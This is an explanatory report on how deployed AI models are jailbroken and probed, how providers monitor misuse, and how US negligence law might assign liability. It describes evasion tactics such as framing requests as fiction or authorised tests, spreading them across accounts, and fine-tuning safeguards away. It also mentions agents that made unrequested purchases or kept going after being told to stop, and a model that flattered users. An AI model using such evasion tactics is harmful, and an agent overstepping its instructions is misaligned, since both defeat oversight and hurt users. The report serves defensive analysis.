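# Adversarial misuse of deployed AI systems and liability for ongoing monitoring

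## What adversarial misuse, monitoring and liability mean

Adversarial misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. For example, someone might ask a chatbot or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) for a phishing email, malware or help planning an assault. The companies that run these systems expect misuse and set up safeguards against it. They filter inputs and outputs, check identities, ban accounts and train models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards and draws out help they should have blocked. Probing is repeatedly trying inputs to find a jailbreak. Monitoring is watching how a model is used after release to detect, stop or report misuse.

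An accidental failure, by contrast, is unintended harm caused by an error. The line between the two is not always clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate "as intended by its developer or user". A jailbroken model operates as its user intends but against its developer's intentions.

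Most AI products involve a developer, which trains a model and decides how to release it, and a deployer, which builds that model into its own product, such as a travel firm's booking assistant. The form of release matters just as much. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can see how it is used and cut off access. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it.

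### The path of a request

A request to a hosted model comes from an account. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) points out that developers can require proof of age or profession before giving a user access to certain capabilities. But when someone uses the model through a deployer's product, the developer may see only the deployer's account. In *API safeguards tools*, Anthropic invites deployers, but does not require them, to pass on an identifier for each end user, scrambled to protect privacy, so that it can trace violations more precisely.

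The next safeguard is an input filter, usually a classifier, which is a separate AI system that sorts requests into suspect and harmless. For the release of its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic built classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a weaker model answers any request that triggers one of these classifiers, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder response, giving the model extra instructions to steer its reply, and a harsher one, stopping the reply altogether in a narrow set of cases.

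Filters also produce false alarms, meaning they flag innocent use as misuse. Anthropic accepted some false alarms when it set Fable 5's classifiers cautiously. The classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes both false alarms and real misuse. Better engineering will only partly solve this problem, because a security professional and a criminal may type the same question.

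If the request gets through, the model may still refuse, and another filter can check its reply. OpenAI says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that its automated tools cover prompts, replies and uploaded files. It usually issues a warning or blocks the reply, and reserves bans for egregious behaviour. Reports from other people can also trigger a review. Engineers call this use of several independent safeguards "defence in depth", since another may work if one fails.

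The log, the stored record of the exchange, largely determines what can happen afterwards. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff read a flagged conversation in context, together with the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a signal and miss the intent behind it. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, pass it up for closer review or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI also acts against the person's other accounts and tries to block new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police where conversations point to an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The document gives no figures for how many flags reach each stage.

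OpenAI's wording on referrals to the police has become firmer. In August 2025, *Helping people when they need it most* said only that the company "may refer" imminent threats of serious physical harm to law enforcement. Both versions are company policy, which OpenAI can rewrite. A duty to warn, by contrast, is a legal obligation to alert a person at risk, or the police, to a known danger.

### Where attackers probe, and how providers watch

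An attacker can probe nearly every point on this path. They can open new accounts or steal a paying customer's login. To get past the filters and the model, they can reword a harmful request, for instance by presenting it as fiction or as an authorised safety test. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training a private copy further on their own data. Ramakrishnan notes that an attacker may try to use this service to train the safeguards away. The most patient attackers split the work into many ordinary-looking tasks and spread them across sessions and accounts.

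Real-time filters are the only form of monitoring that can stop an answer before it reaches the user. But they typically judge one exchange at a time, which helps attackers who spread a harmful request over several exchanges.

Later review of logs is meant to close that gap. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this after giving its model Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024. A request to click a button on a website could come from someone testing the site or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and one click isn't enough to tell which. So a model first condenses each interaction to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The system then combines a user's summaries, often hundreds of them, into a report on the overall pattern, grades it for harm and cites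 sample interactions. A human reviewer reads the reports graded most harmful, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and can warn or ban the user.

Anthropic's staff compared the summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm was present. This tested only the summaries, and it is harder to know how much misuse the whole system misses. The method did catch attempts to buy components for explosives, which its designers had not listed. Sumers and colleagues also kept the summariser's exact instructions secret, because attackers can target a monitor that reads their text.

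The third form of monitoring follows an account over time, so repeated probing makes a user easier to detect. For example, someone might ask a company's travel assistant for a phishing email, supposedly to test security, and slightly reword the request after being refused. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for runs of near-duplicates of refused requests and for abrupt shifts from harmless questions to sensitive ones. Anthropic compares spikes in an account's activity with typical use and also watches hacker forums. The company doubts that anyone can prevent every jailbreak. Its stated aim with Fable 5 is to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that they can be detected before attackers use them at scale.

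This monitoring requires stored data, and many business customers do not want their data stored. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of logs with Fable 5, met resistance, especially from regulated industries, and announced a compromise in September 2026. Under Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a customer can keep the logs in its own cloud account while Anthropic's automated systems search them, and the flags go to the customer's staff with no human review at Anthropic. OpenAI had previewed a similar design in August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), under which it would learn the category and severity of an alert but none of the content. Developers can therefore monitor use without any of their staff reading customer data, which will matter in court because liability can depend heavily on what a company knew.

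### Attackers, victims and plain errors

A user who rewords a request for a phishing email is an attacker, and the victim is whoever opens the email. It makes sense to refuse the request, ban the user and report them to the police.

Acting against an account makes little sense when its holder is the victim of prompt injection. In such an attack, a third party hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an incoming message, and the model follows them against its user's interests, perhaps by sending out private files. The account looks suspicious although its holder has done nothing wrong. Anthropic addressed misuse and prompt injection separately when it prepared its computer-use tool for launch. It built an option to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse, and it built protections for users against prompt injection.

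Sometimes there is no attacker. Ramakrishnan cites Operator, an OpenAI agent that spent $31 of its user's money on eggs without any instruction that would warrant the purchase. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop. In the lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves, which make up much of the first wave of litigation against developers, nobody set out to misuse the system either.

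These distinctions can be hard to draw in practice. To the provider, a thief using a stolen login looks like the customer. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points to casual users who feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, as people did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. A series of refused requests shows that someone is testing the safeguards, but it doesn't show their motive.

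### Why a developer cannot watch an open-weight model

Every step described so far depends on users reaching the model through the provider's computers. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the model's weights online. These are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so people who download them can run copies on their own machines without sending their prompts to the developer. The developer then cannot check who these users are, look for misuse or close an account.

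A developer cannot ensure that the safeguards on an open-weight model stay in place. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can publish filters alongside the model, but anyone who holds the model can trivially switch them off. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

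Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would still work after it took the files down.

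Some monitoring of open-weight models is still possible. A company that runs one on its own servers for customers can log and filter like any other host, and a developer can offer limited access first and study how people use the model before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues also stress the benefits of openness, above all research that outsiders could not do on a closed system. But after release, the developer can rely only on the safeguards it built in beforehand. A claim that the developer was careless would have to rest mainly on its decision to release the model and its preparation for the release, since it could have monitored little afterwards.

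### Negligence and its alternatives

Suppose an attacker jailbreaks a hosted model and uses it to injure a stranger, who sues the developer. In the United States, the most likely claim is negligence, meaning liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan considers it the only tort (a civil wrong that entitles the victim to compensation) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) sets out the elements of negligence. The injured person has to prove that the claim is more likely than not to be true.

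The developer must have owed the victim a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. Courts read this duty broadly, with an exception that complicates misuse cases. People generally have no duty to stop a third party from doing harm unless, for example, they had custody of that person or actively increased the danger.

Breach means falling short of the care a reasonable developer would have taken. Following industry practice is not a full defence if the whole industry is lax, but developers don't have to adopt new research that few have put into practice. Log review that looked optional a few years ago could become part of reasonable care as more companies adopt it. Choi leans towards judging developers as courts judge doctors, by the customs of their field, because practice is changing too fast for a single standard.

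Causation has two parts. First, the injury must be one that would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. A developer can reply that a better filter would not have stopped this attacker. Second, the link between the carelessness and the injury must not be too remote or unforeseeable. Developers may argue that they could not foresee malicious prompts, but Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger. A crime can also count as a superseding cause, a later act that a court treats as ending the earlier party's responsibility.

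Finally, a negligence claim requires damage, normally to a person's body or property. A developer that does no monitoring is not liable in negligence if no damage results. Purely financial loss is often not enough, which is a serious gap because fraud is a common form of misuse. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam may have a weaker claim than someone with a broken arm.

Under strict liability, the developer would pay whether or not it had taken reasonable care. Product liability requires the makers and sellers of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes. However, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product.

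### Three questions

Attacks can differ from accidents in how often they cause the same injury. Qi and colleagues observe that if a failure would occur by chance once in a million uses, an attacker may be able to trigger it every time.

Can the law require developers to keep monitoring deployed AI systems when monitoring reduces users' privacy, produces false alarms and cannot cover open-weight models running on other people's computers?

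An attacker who causes harm may be untraceable or unable to pay for it, which leaves the victim, the deployer or the developer to bear the loss. If the developer is held liable, legislators still have to decide whether one that monitored diligently deserves a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from liability if it meets stated conditions.

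## How attacks differ from accidents, and when monitoring deters them

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and many other fields separate safety, which means preventing accidents, from security, which means stopping attackers. Qi and colleagues apply the distinction to AI and argue that managing its risks requires both. They compare what each discipline protects, what threats it expects and how it reasons about them. The distinction matters for monitoring because attackers, unlike accidents, can adapt to a safeguard.

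### What safety and security protect

Safety work is meant to stop a system from harming the world around it, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, while security work is meant to protect the system from people who want to tamper with it or exploit it. For an AI model, security includes keeping the training data secret and making sure the safeguards still work when someone tries to break them.

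People can therefore disagree about whether the same jailbreak matters. Qi and colleagues give the example of a jailbroken chatbot that explains how to build a bomb. Critics of jailbreak research often reply that such answers are naive and impractical, so nobody is in more danger than before. From a security point of view, the jailbreak is a failure however poor the answer, because an outsider has defeated a safeguard. Qi and colleagues defend the security view, arguing that the models behind the safeguards keep getting more capable. In a negligence case, the critics' view would probably count for more, since the claim requires damage.

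Safety work mostly deals with faults that nobody intended, such as a model performing badly in conditions unlike its training data, while security work assumes an adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to catch random corruption. But a forger can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To stop forgery, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

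Similarly, Qi and colleagues point out that refusal training and filters reduce accidental harm, even though jailbreaks get around them. They want evaluators to measure protection against accidents and against attacks separately, because a filter's record with ordinary users is weak evidence of how well it will stop someone who is studying it.

Some casual users send hostile inputs out of curiosity, which is not clearly either an attack or an accident. They may intend no harm, but their experiments can help people who do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) notes that a release lets many more people look for ways around the safeguards. Some will share what they find, and a criminal with no technical skill can then copy it. A developer that dismissed curious users as harmless would overlook this risk, but banning them all would turn away many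 legitimate customers.

### Average cases and worst cases

The frequency of a known type of accident is usually fairly stable, so engineers can estimate it from past data and try to choose the design d that minimises E[L(d, x)], the expected loss over ordinary inputs x. Qi and colleagues treat refusal training as an example of this approach. Developers collect examples of prohibited requests and train the model to answer fewer of them, which reduces the average risk over that collection.

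An attacker picks inputs deliberately, not at random. Security engineers therefore choose the design d that minimises the maximum of L(d, x) over all inputs x an attacker could send, where L(d, x) is the loss that input x causes under design d. This is a minimax problem.

A safeguard that performs better against accidents can perform worse against attacks. Suppose that filter A fails on one request in a million, always because of the same odd wording. Filter B fails on one request in 10,000, but at random, so no wording works better than any other. Over 100 million ordinary requests, A fails about 100 times and B about 10,000 times, so A looks far better. But an attacker who learns the odd wording gets past A on every attempt, while still getting past B only about once in 10,000 attempts. Qi and colleagues warn that a one-in-a-million accident can become a certainty in this way.

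Security researchers often judge a defence by its worst case, so a single successful attack can be enough to discredit it. That standard would be hard to apply in law, because probably no safeguard on a current AI model would meet it. It also leaves out the time and money an attacker spends searching for the worst input, and monitoring can interrupt that search.

Statistics can still help estimate misuse. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a developer's tests but likely to appear among billions of real requests. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. Even queries that the model nearly always refused often had a small chance of producing one. They then used the highest probabilities in the test sample to extrapolate how high the probability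 for the worst query would be in a larger sample. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt. They are therefore more reliable for many people who each try something once than for one person who learns from every refusal.

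### A thousand attempts

A simple example shows how much an attacker can achieve by persisting, and how much a ban can reduce that. The numbers are invented, and the calculations are original to this report.

Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, because the chance that they all fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A developer who made 100 such attempts before release would have about a 90% chance of seeing none succeed.

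Now suppose the provider monitors the account, and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of triggering a ban. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.001 and loses the account with probability 0.999 × 0.01, or 0.00999. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being banned is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or about 9%. A detector that misses 99% of failed attempts still cuts the attacker's chances by a factor of seven, because each failed attempt is another chance of detection.

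This protection disappears if accounts are easy to replace. With ten fresh accounts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61%. An account lasts 91 attempts on average, so ten accounts allow roughly 910, nearly as many as the attacker had without monitoring. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) evaluates defences that track users over time, and states that they assume the provider can link an attacker's sessions to a stable identity. It suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make throwaway accounts harder to obtain.

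The provider could instead make the detector stricter. If each failed attempt carried a 10% chance of a ban, one account would give the attacker only a 1% chance of success, and it would take almost a hundred accounts to get back to 61%. But the stricter detector would also ban more legitimate users. A security professional whose work led to 50 refused requests would have a 39% chance of losing the account under the original detector and a 99% chance under the stricter one. Checking identities more carefully would hinder attackers as much with fewer mistaken bans, though users would lose some privacy.

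The example unrealistically treats every attempt as equally likely to work. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk often lies in a few queries that are unusually likely to succeed. In an extreme case, one wording in 1,000 would always work and the rest never would. An attacker who tried 1,000 wordings drawn at random would still have a 63% chance of finding one that works, and could then reuse it to succeed in all of the next 1,000 attempts, compared with about one more success if every attempt had equal odds.

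The first success and the time the provider takes to notice therefore matter much more than the average success rate suggests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that at least one of many future queries will be dangerously reliable, using a formula of the same form as the one for repeated attempts. If each query stays below the danger level with probability q, the chance that at least one of n queries is dangerous is 1 − q^n. When n is in the millions, this chance can be high even if q is very close to 1.

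### Repairing what monitoring finds

Banning an attacker leaves the weakness they exploited in place for the next one. Monitoring therefore has a lasting benefit only if the developer also repairs the weaknesses it reveals.

Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that some harmful prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails, whether or not prompt length is limited. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

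The formal proof seems to establish less than this conclusion. It shows that a statement about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt is unprovable, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a trivial exception to the conclusion. Vassilev's practical argument is more persuasive. Language is ambiguous enough that people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and nobody could test every prompt that fits into a modern model. Even among known techniques, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted more than 100 million ways to combine the 67 jailbreak building blocks they assembled in *AI Security Leaderboard*.

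Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompts that get through, and a prompt that gets past the old rules may fail against new ones. Vassilev therefore recommends that organisations keep searching for new attacks and updating their rules.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, take up the case of safeguards that change. They start with a finite list of N possible attacks and divide time into rounds. In each round, testing or incident reports reveal some of the attacks that still work. They make three assumptions:

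- Every attack that still works has at least some minimum chance, ε, of coming to light in each round.
- The developer repairs it by the next round.
- Later updates do not undo earlier repairs.

The chance that a particular attack still works after t rounds is then at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that any of the N attacks still works is at most N times that bound, which also shrinks towards zero, so the developer will eventually block the whole list. For example, with 10,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the developer can be 95% confident of having blocked them all after 1,221 rounds. A list of a million attacks would take only 1,682 rounds, because the waiting time grows with the logarithm of N.

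That speed depends heavily on the first assumption. A 1% chance of finding each of a million attacks means finding about 10,000 in the first round. Majumdar and Chavan also consider a slower process, in which each round tests one attack picked at random from the list. If each repair blocks only the attack tested, clearing a list of 10,000 takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and one repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 519 rounds. A developer that fixes the underlying weakness will make much faster progress than one that adds each reported prompt to a blocklist.

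The result changes when the list of attacks keeps growing. New attacks become possible when a developer allows longer conversations or connects the model to more tools. Suppose the list is endless and the developer permanently blocks one attack per round, in order. After round 500, the first 500 attacks no longer work, but attack 501 still does. The developer eventually blocks every attack on the list, yet after any number of rounds some attacks still work.

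A developer can therefore keep improving its safeguards for years and still be open to attack on any given day. Under these assumptions, a developer could meet a legal duty to keep finding and repairing weaknesses, but not a duty to remove every one.

Majumdar and Chavan caution that an incident report can help prevent a repeat, but only after someone has suffered the first attack.

### When an attacker gives up

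In the second part of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan examine whether attackers would bother to look for the remaining weaknesses. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. The developer chooses its defences, and the attacker then decides how much effort, a, to put into searching for a weakness.

The attacker and the developer race to find a weakness. The attacker finds it at rate ra, where a is the attacker's effort and r is the productivity of each unit of effort, and the developer finds it at rate m. The attacker's chance of finding it first is ra / (ra + m). If that happens, the attack stays usable until the developer repairs the weakness, which takes 1/μ on average, where μ is the repair rate. Monitoring could raise both m and μ. A developer that spots suspicious probing may find the weakness before the attacker does,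 and one that spots successful misuse can repair the weakness sooner.

The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the attack stays usable, and each unit of effort costs c_A. The expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − c_A × a.

The first small unit of effort brings in vr/(mμ) and costs c_A. Further effort brings in less and less, so if the first unit isn't worth its cost, the attacker does best to stay away. This happens when

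mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr/c_A.

Since m and μ multiply each other, faster repair can make up for slower discovery, and vice versa. An attacker with a larger θ is harder to deter, because the prize is bigger, the search is more productive or effort is less burdensome.

Below the threshold, the chance of a compromise is 1 − √(mμ/θ). The table uses this formula with θ = 4 and r = 1. For comparison, the last column shows the chance of an accident that occurs at a fixed rate of 1 unless the developer finds the fault first.

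| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise by the attacker | Chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 29% | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 29% | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 33% |

*Own calculations from Majumdar and Chavan's formulas. The accident column is an addition to their model.*

In the first row, an attack and an accident each have a 50% chance. Doubling the repair rate cuts the chance of an attack to 29%, because the attacker gains less from success and so searches less. The chance of an accident stays at 50%, because faster repair only shortens the harm that follows. Faster discovery does make accidents less likely, but their probability, 1 / (1 + m), never reaches zero, whereas an attacker who sees the defences can decide not to attack.

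Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both at the Federal Reserve, make the same distinction between accidents and attacks. Their paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, studies what could go wrong when many financial firms rely on the same AI model. They call an event unintentional if its trigger does not depend on the firm's defences, as with a faulty software update. In an intentional event, an attacker chooses the time and target as the best response to those defences.

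The amount of probing a developer sees can be a misleading measure of its security, because a rise in blocked attempts could mean that the defences are getting better. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker may search harder when discovery improves, to avoid losing the race. With μ = 1 and θ = 4, raising m from 0.25 to 1 increases the attacker's effort from 0.75 to 1, while the chance of a compromise falls from 75% to 50%.

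None of these percentages estimates the risk to a real AI system. Majumdar and Chavan describe their parameters as illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee say that measuring such quantities in practice is the central open problem for their own models. Theory identifies the quantities that matter and shows how they combine, but the actual rates have to come from tests and records of misuse.

A developer that could deter an attacker might still decide that doing so costs too much. In the model, the developer weighs the cost of better defences against L, its loss for each unit of time that an attack stays usable. With L = 8 and the values in the table's first row, deterrence is the cheapest option if raising the discovery rate by one unit costs at most 1, or if raising the repair rate by one unit costs at most 0.25. At higher costs, the developer is better off tolerating some attacks, although it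 may still pay for partial improvements.

If third parties suffer three quarters of the harm and the developer pays them nothing, L falls from 8 to 2. Both price limits also fall by three quarters, so the developer will pay for deterrence in fewer cases. Liability that made the developer compensate them would restore the higher limits. Majumdar and Chavan do not discuss liability, but Nagaraj and Lee reach a related result for firms whose systems can infect one another. Each firm spends too little on prevention because it ignores the danger to the others, and the shortfall is largest for the firms that could spread the most harm. Courts also weigh costs and benefits in negligence cases, but they count the victim's loss as well as the defendant's.

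### Attackers who are hard to deter

The deterrence condition assumes a rational attacker who knows how good the defences are. Real attackers may know very little. Developers have good reason to keep parts of their monitoring secret, but an attacker who underestimates the defences will probe anyway. Secrecy may help developers catch attackers while doing less to discourage them. To deter attackers, developers have to make the general strength of their monitoring known without revealing the details.

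Attackers also want different things. Nagaraj and Lee contrast criminals after money, who avoid well-defended targets, with state-backed attackers and people bent on disruption, who may hardly care about the cost. In Majumdar and Chavan's terms, these groups have different values of θ. Defences with m = μ = 2 fully deter an attacker with θ = 4. If the prize is worth four times as much, or if automation cuts the cost of searching to a quarter, θ rises to 16 and the chance of a compromise rises from zero to 50%. Cheap AI agents could cause such a rise even if attackers' motives stayed the same.

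A record of few incidents can therefore be misleading. Nagaraj and Lee argue that past incidents come mostly from attackers who seek profit and choose easy targets. We can learn little from these incidents about the rarer attacker who would sacrifice a lot to do great damage.

Clymer and colleagues allow for this variety by modelling a range of attackers, each willing to spend a different amount of time, instead of using a single threshold. They consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who want an AI assistant's help in causing large-scale harm. The developer hires a red team, people who attack the safeguards on its behalf, to measure how long it takes to get around them. It adds this delay to the time a novice would otherwise need. For example, if a plan takes ten days with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards add twenty, the novice reaches the same chance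 of success on day 30. Novices who would have given up by then are no longer a threat.

Clymer and colleagues treat a ban as one more delay. Banning members of the red team would slow down the test, so the developer only tells them when they would have lost an account and adds to their score the time needed to get past the identity checks and open a new one, which a separate team measures. In the earlier example, an attacker needs about eleven accounts on average to succeed, so identity checks that take a day's work per account would add ten or eleven days. Some attackers would give up over that and others would not, so this kind of deterrence reduces the risk gradually and never to exactly zero, unlike in the table.

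The method also requires the developer to keep testing after release. In one simulation, a jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable level because novices need weeks or months of help to do serious damage. A developer that notices and responds within one month would be in time. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that the argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm.

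The same problem affects the deterrence condition, because Majumdar and Chavan measure an attack's value by how long it stays usable. That fits a criminal who uses a jailbreak for weeks to write scam messages, but not someone who needs a single dangerous answer or an intruder who copies a secret file once. If success brings a one-off prize V, the attacker's expected profit becomes V × ra / (ra + m) − c_A × a, and deterrence requires m ≥ Vr/c_A. The repair rate μ does not appear in this condition, so when Vr/c_A = 4, doubling μ has no effect and the developer has to raise m to 4. Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion for irreversible harm. In their model, monitoring cannot stop an event that is complete the instant it begins, and the only remedy is to remove the dangerous ability in advance.

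When an attacker can do harm immediately, a filter that blocks the answer is much more useful than a review of the logs the next day. The review can still identify the attacker and help protect the next victim.

### Repairs that come undone

Both the repair result and the promise of steady improvement depend on repairs surviving later updates. Developers update their models often, and the evidence that repairs last is mixed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran matched attacks on three versions of Anthropic's models. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but the next minor release, Fable 5.1, lost most of the gain. The weak points also moved from one type of request to another. The study warns against relying on the previous version's test results, even after a small upgrade.

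*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism. Earlier research had found that GPT-4's safeguards were much weaker in languages with little training data. Among the 2025 models, GPT-5.1 still did worse in Hausa than in English, but Claude 4.5 Opus did better. One hypothesis in the paper is that developers used the earlier findings to train their newer models.

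Even a small rate of relapse changes the long-run result. Suppose that in each round a developer has a 1% chance of repairing any attack that works, and each repaired attack has a 0.1% chance of working again. The share of working attacks then settles at 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%. On a list of 10,000, around 900 would work at any time, however long the developer kept going. If repairs lasted, the number would fall to zero. (This is an original calculation and not part of Majumdar and Chavan's paper.)

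Majumdar and Chavan propose a check for whether updating a filter has reopened old weaknesses. The developer keeps a growing collection of known attacks and another of harmless requests, and each new version of the filter must block everything in the first and allow everything in the second. Without the harmless requests, a filter could pass by blocking every input. If a model's answers vary between attempts, one successful retest is not enough, and the developer must also state what failure rate it accepts. Passing the check shows only that the known attacks still fail. But the check would leave a record of its results, which could become important evidence if someone used a reopened weakness to cause harm.

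### Attackers who go elsewhere

Majumdar and Chavan assume that an attacker can only attack one target or give up. In practice, attackers can choose among many AI models. Timm and colleagues estimate that the cost of finding a broadly effective jailbreak differs more than a hundredfold between leading models, and they warn that terrorists and other attackers could look for the cheapest one to jailbreak.

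Adding a second model to the game shows how this affects deterrence. Suppose two developers both start with m = μ = 1, and take v = 4 and r = c_A = 1, so that θ = 4. Attacking either model brings an expected profit of 1. The first developer now doubles its repair rate. An attack on its model still pays, but the expected profit falls to 0.17, so a rational attacker turns to the second model and has a 50% chance of success there. The first developer sees its attacks disappear, although the public is no safer than before. (This extension is an original calculation too.)

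Effort can also shift within a single service. Nagaraj and Lee consider an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a channel the defender watches and one it cannot watch. Better detection makes the watched channel less rewarding, so the attacker moves effort to the unwatched one. In one version of their formula, returns grow with the square root of effort and the two channels start out equally rewarding, so the attacker splits the effort evenly. If detection halves the return from the watched channel, the unwatched channel's share of the effort rises from 50% to 80%, and the harm done through it rises by 26%. Total harm still falls by 21%. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how serious the harm in the unwatched channel is, and Nagaraj and Lee are most concerned about cases where that harm is irreversible.

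Their result depends on the attacker's total effort staying the same, whereas in Majumdar and Chavan's model the attacker can cut back or stop. Which assumption is closer to the truth probably varies by attacker. A fraudster with other ways to make money may give up on AI, but a state-backed team with a fixed budget and task will look for another way in.

Open-weight models make switching especially easy. Majumdar and Chavan assume that a repair ends the attacker's access, but a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy keeps working for as long as the attacker keeps that copy. Close monitoring of a hosted model therefore reduces total harm most when that model can do something that open-weight models cannot.

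## Existing tort law when a criminal uses the product

When the victim of an attack sues, the developer may reply that the attacker could have used many other models. Nobody can be sure how a court would treat that reply, because courts have barely begun to apply negligence law to general-purpose AI. But they have long applied it to other businesses whose products criminals use, such as gun shops and fertiliser makers, and lawyers on both sides will argue from those cases.

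*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a basic example. A company releases a powerful model without carefully assessing how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, a criminal uses the model to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of property damage. The criminal could not have done this without the model, or with a version that had reasonable safeguards. Van der Merwe and colleagues think the developer is plausibly liable under existing law, although courts in some states might refuse to consider the claim at all.

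Each American state has its own tort law, so lawyers often argue from the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. A Restatement does not bind a court until that court adopts it, but the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2011), a business lobby, wrote that most American judges treat the Restatement of Torts as "the Holy Grail". The most relevant volume of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* here is the one on physical and emotional harm, which covers duty, causation and the scope of liability.

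### Selling something that criminals can use

Under section 19 of that volume, a defendant's conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else, as when a person hands car keys to a drunk friend. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, show that section 19 has a much broader effect when combined with sections 37 and 34. Under section 37, people who have created no risk generally owe no duty of care, which implies that people who have created part of a risk do owe one. Under section 34, a third party's independent act does not end the first party's liability if the harm was among the risks that made the first party careless. Together, these sections require anyone whose activity raises the risk of a crime to take reasonable care against it. A jury decides whether they did and, if they did not, divides the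 damages between them and the criminal.

On that reading, the developer in the worm example clearly owes a duty. Goldberg and Zipursky object that the Restatement describes the law its drafters wanted, whereas courts hold people liable for enabling a crime only on a limited set of grounds. One of their examples is a suit that the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey brought against fertiliser manufacturers after terrorists bombed its buildings. Under the Restatement's approach, a manufacturer that knew of the danger and did nothing to reduce it could be held liable, but a federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1999, finding no duty and no sufficiently close causal link.

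A developer would cite that case because a model, like fertiliser, has mostly legitimate uses. The victim would answer that a fertiliser maker loses track of each bag after selling it, while the developer of a hosted model supplies every answer and can monitor who is asking.

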